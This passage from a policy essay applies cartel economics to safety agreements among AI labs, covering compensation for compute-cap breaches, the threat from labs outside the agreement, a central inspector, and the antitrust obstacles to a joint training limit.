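Some cartels avoid this by relying less on punishment. Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, finds that cartels with a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for handling variations in demand, were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fail. Troubled cartels probably retaliate more often, so this doesn't prove that retaliation destroys them. Still, labs could use compensation for small breaches. A lab that exceeded its compute cap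 by 10% in one quarter could let the other labs use that much of its compute in the next, and nobody would have to prove bad intent.

### Labs outside the agreement

Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels most often end because of new competitors or disputes among members over terms, not cheating. A safety agreement that covers only some of the leading labs is also vulnerable to outside competition, since labs that haven't joined can keep training while members hold back.

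Outsiders also make the members more likely to cheat. In an example by Ivaldi and colleagues, a new competitor may appear in any period and eliminate that period's profit from cooperating, so the members have less to lose if the agreement ends. In an extension of this example to n labs, with d = 0.95 and a one-month lag, a 50% chance each month that such a competitor appears reduces the largest workable group from 20 labs to 10.

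The AI Futures Project thinks American limits would be worth having even if China did not join, because Chinese labs would have less capable American models to copy and worse methods to steal, and so would slow down too. This seems plausible for labs that follow closely behind, but less plausible for a lab with good methods of its own. The project also proposes letting the US government relax its limit on risk if China sped up. Such a clause could make labs more willing to join, but would also give every member a reason to exaggerate how fast outsiders were moving. An evaluator, not the members, should judge whether the clause's conditions have been met.

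### A central inspector and competition law

If six labs all inspected each other, they would need 30 separate arrangements, each of which would expose one lab's secrets to a competitor. A central inspector would need only six arrangements, and could also compare the labs and spend more time on the one whose records look odd.

Large cartels have often used outside help. Connor (2011) found that cartels with support from a third party had an average of 15.5 members (median 11), compared with 4.7 (median 4) for those with no known third party. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, a trade association or a government played a key part in every recent international cartel with more than about half a dozen members. Having an outsider organise the group may make large cartels workable, or large cartels may be more likely to seek help.

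If the labs rely on one inspector, a lab that fools it has fooled everybody. The labs should therefore keep looking for outside evidence themselves and send it to the inspector, which would preserve some of the benefit of having many watchers.

Competition authorities have good reason to be wary of such a system. Carlton and Peltzman explain that anything that helps sellers learn each other's prices and quantities sooner also helps them catch cheats and keep prices high. Ivaldi and colleagues add that data on individual companies are more useful for this than industry totals, but even detailed data may not help if they arrive late. An inspector of AI labs needs recent records from each lab, which are the kind of data that would worry a competition authority. The inspector can limit the danger by telling the other labs only whether a lab complied, without revealing prices, customer names or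 release dates.

An agreement between competing labs to hold back better models may still be illegal under American antitrust law, even if the labs' motive is safety, because it leaves customers with worse products than they would otherwise get. ABC News reported Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. That view is easiest to accept for steps a lab can take alone, such as inviting evaluators in, and much harder to accept for a joint limit on training.

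The government could impose the same limit on every lab and send in auditors, as the AI Futures Project proposes, so that the labs would not have to make a deal with each other. Or Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, much as the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918 allowed American exporters to form cartels for their foreign sales. An exemption for AI labs should cover only the agreed limits and the inspector's work, because labs that meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices.
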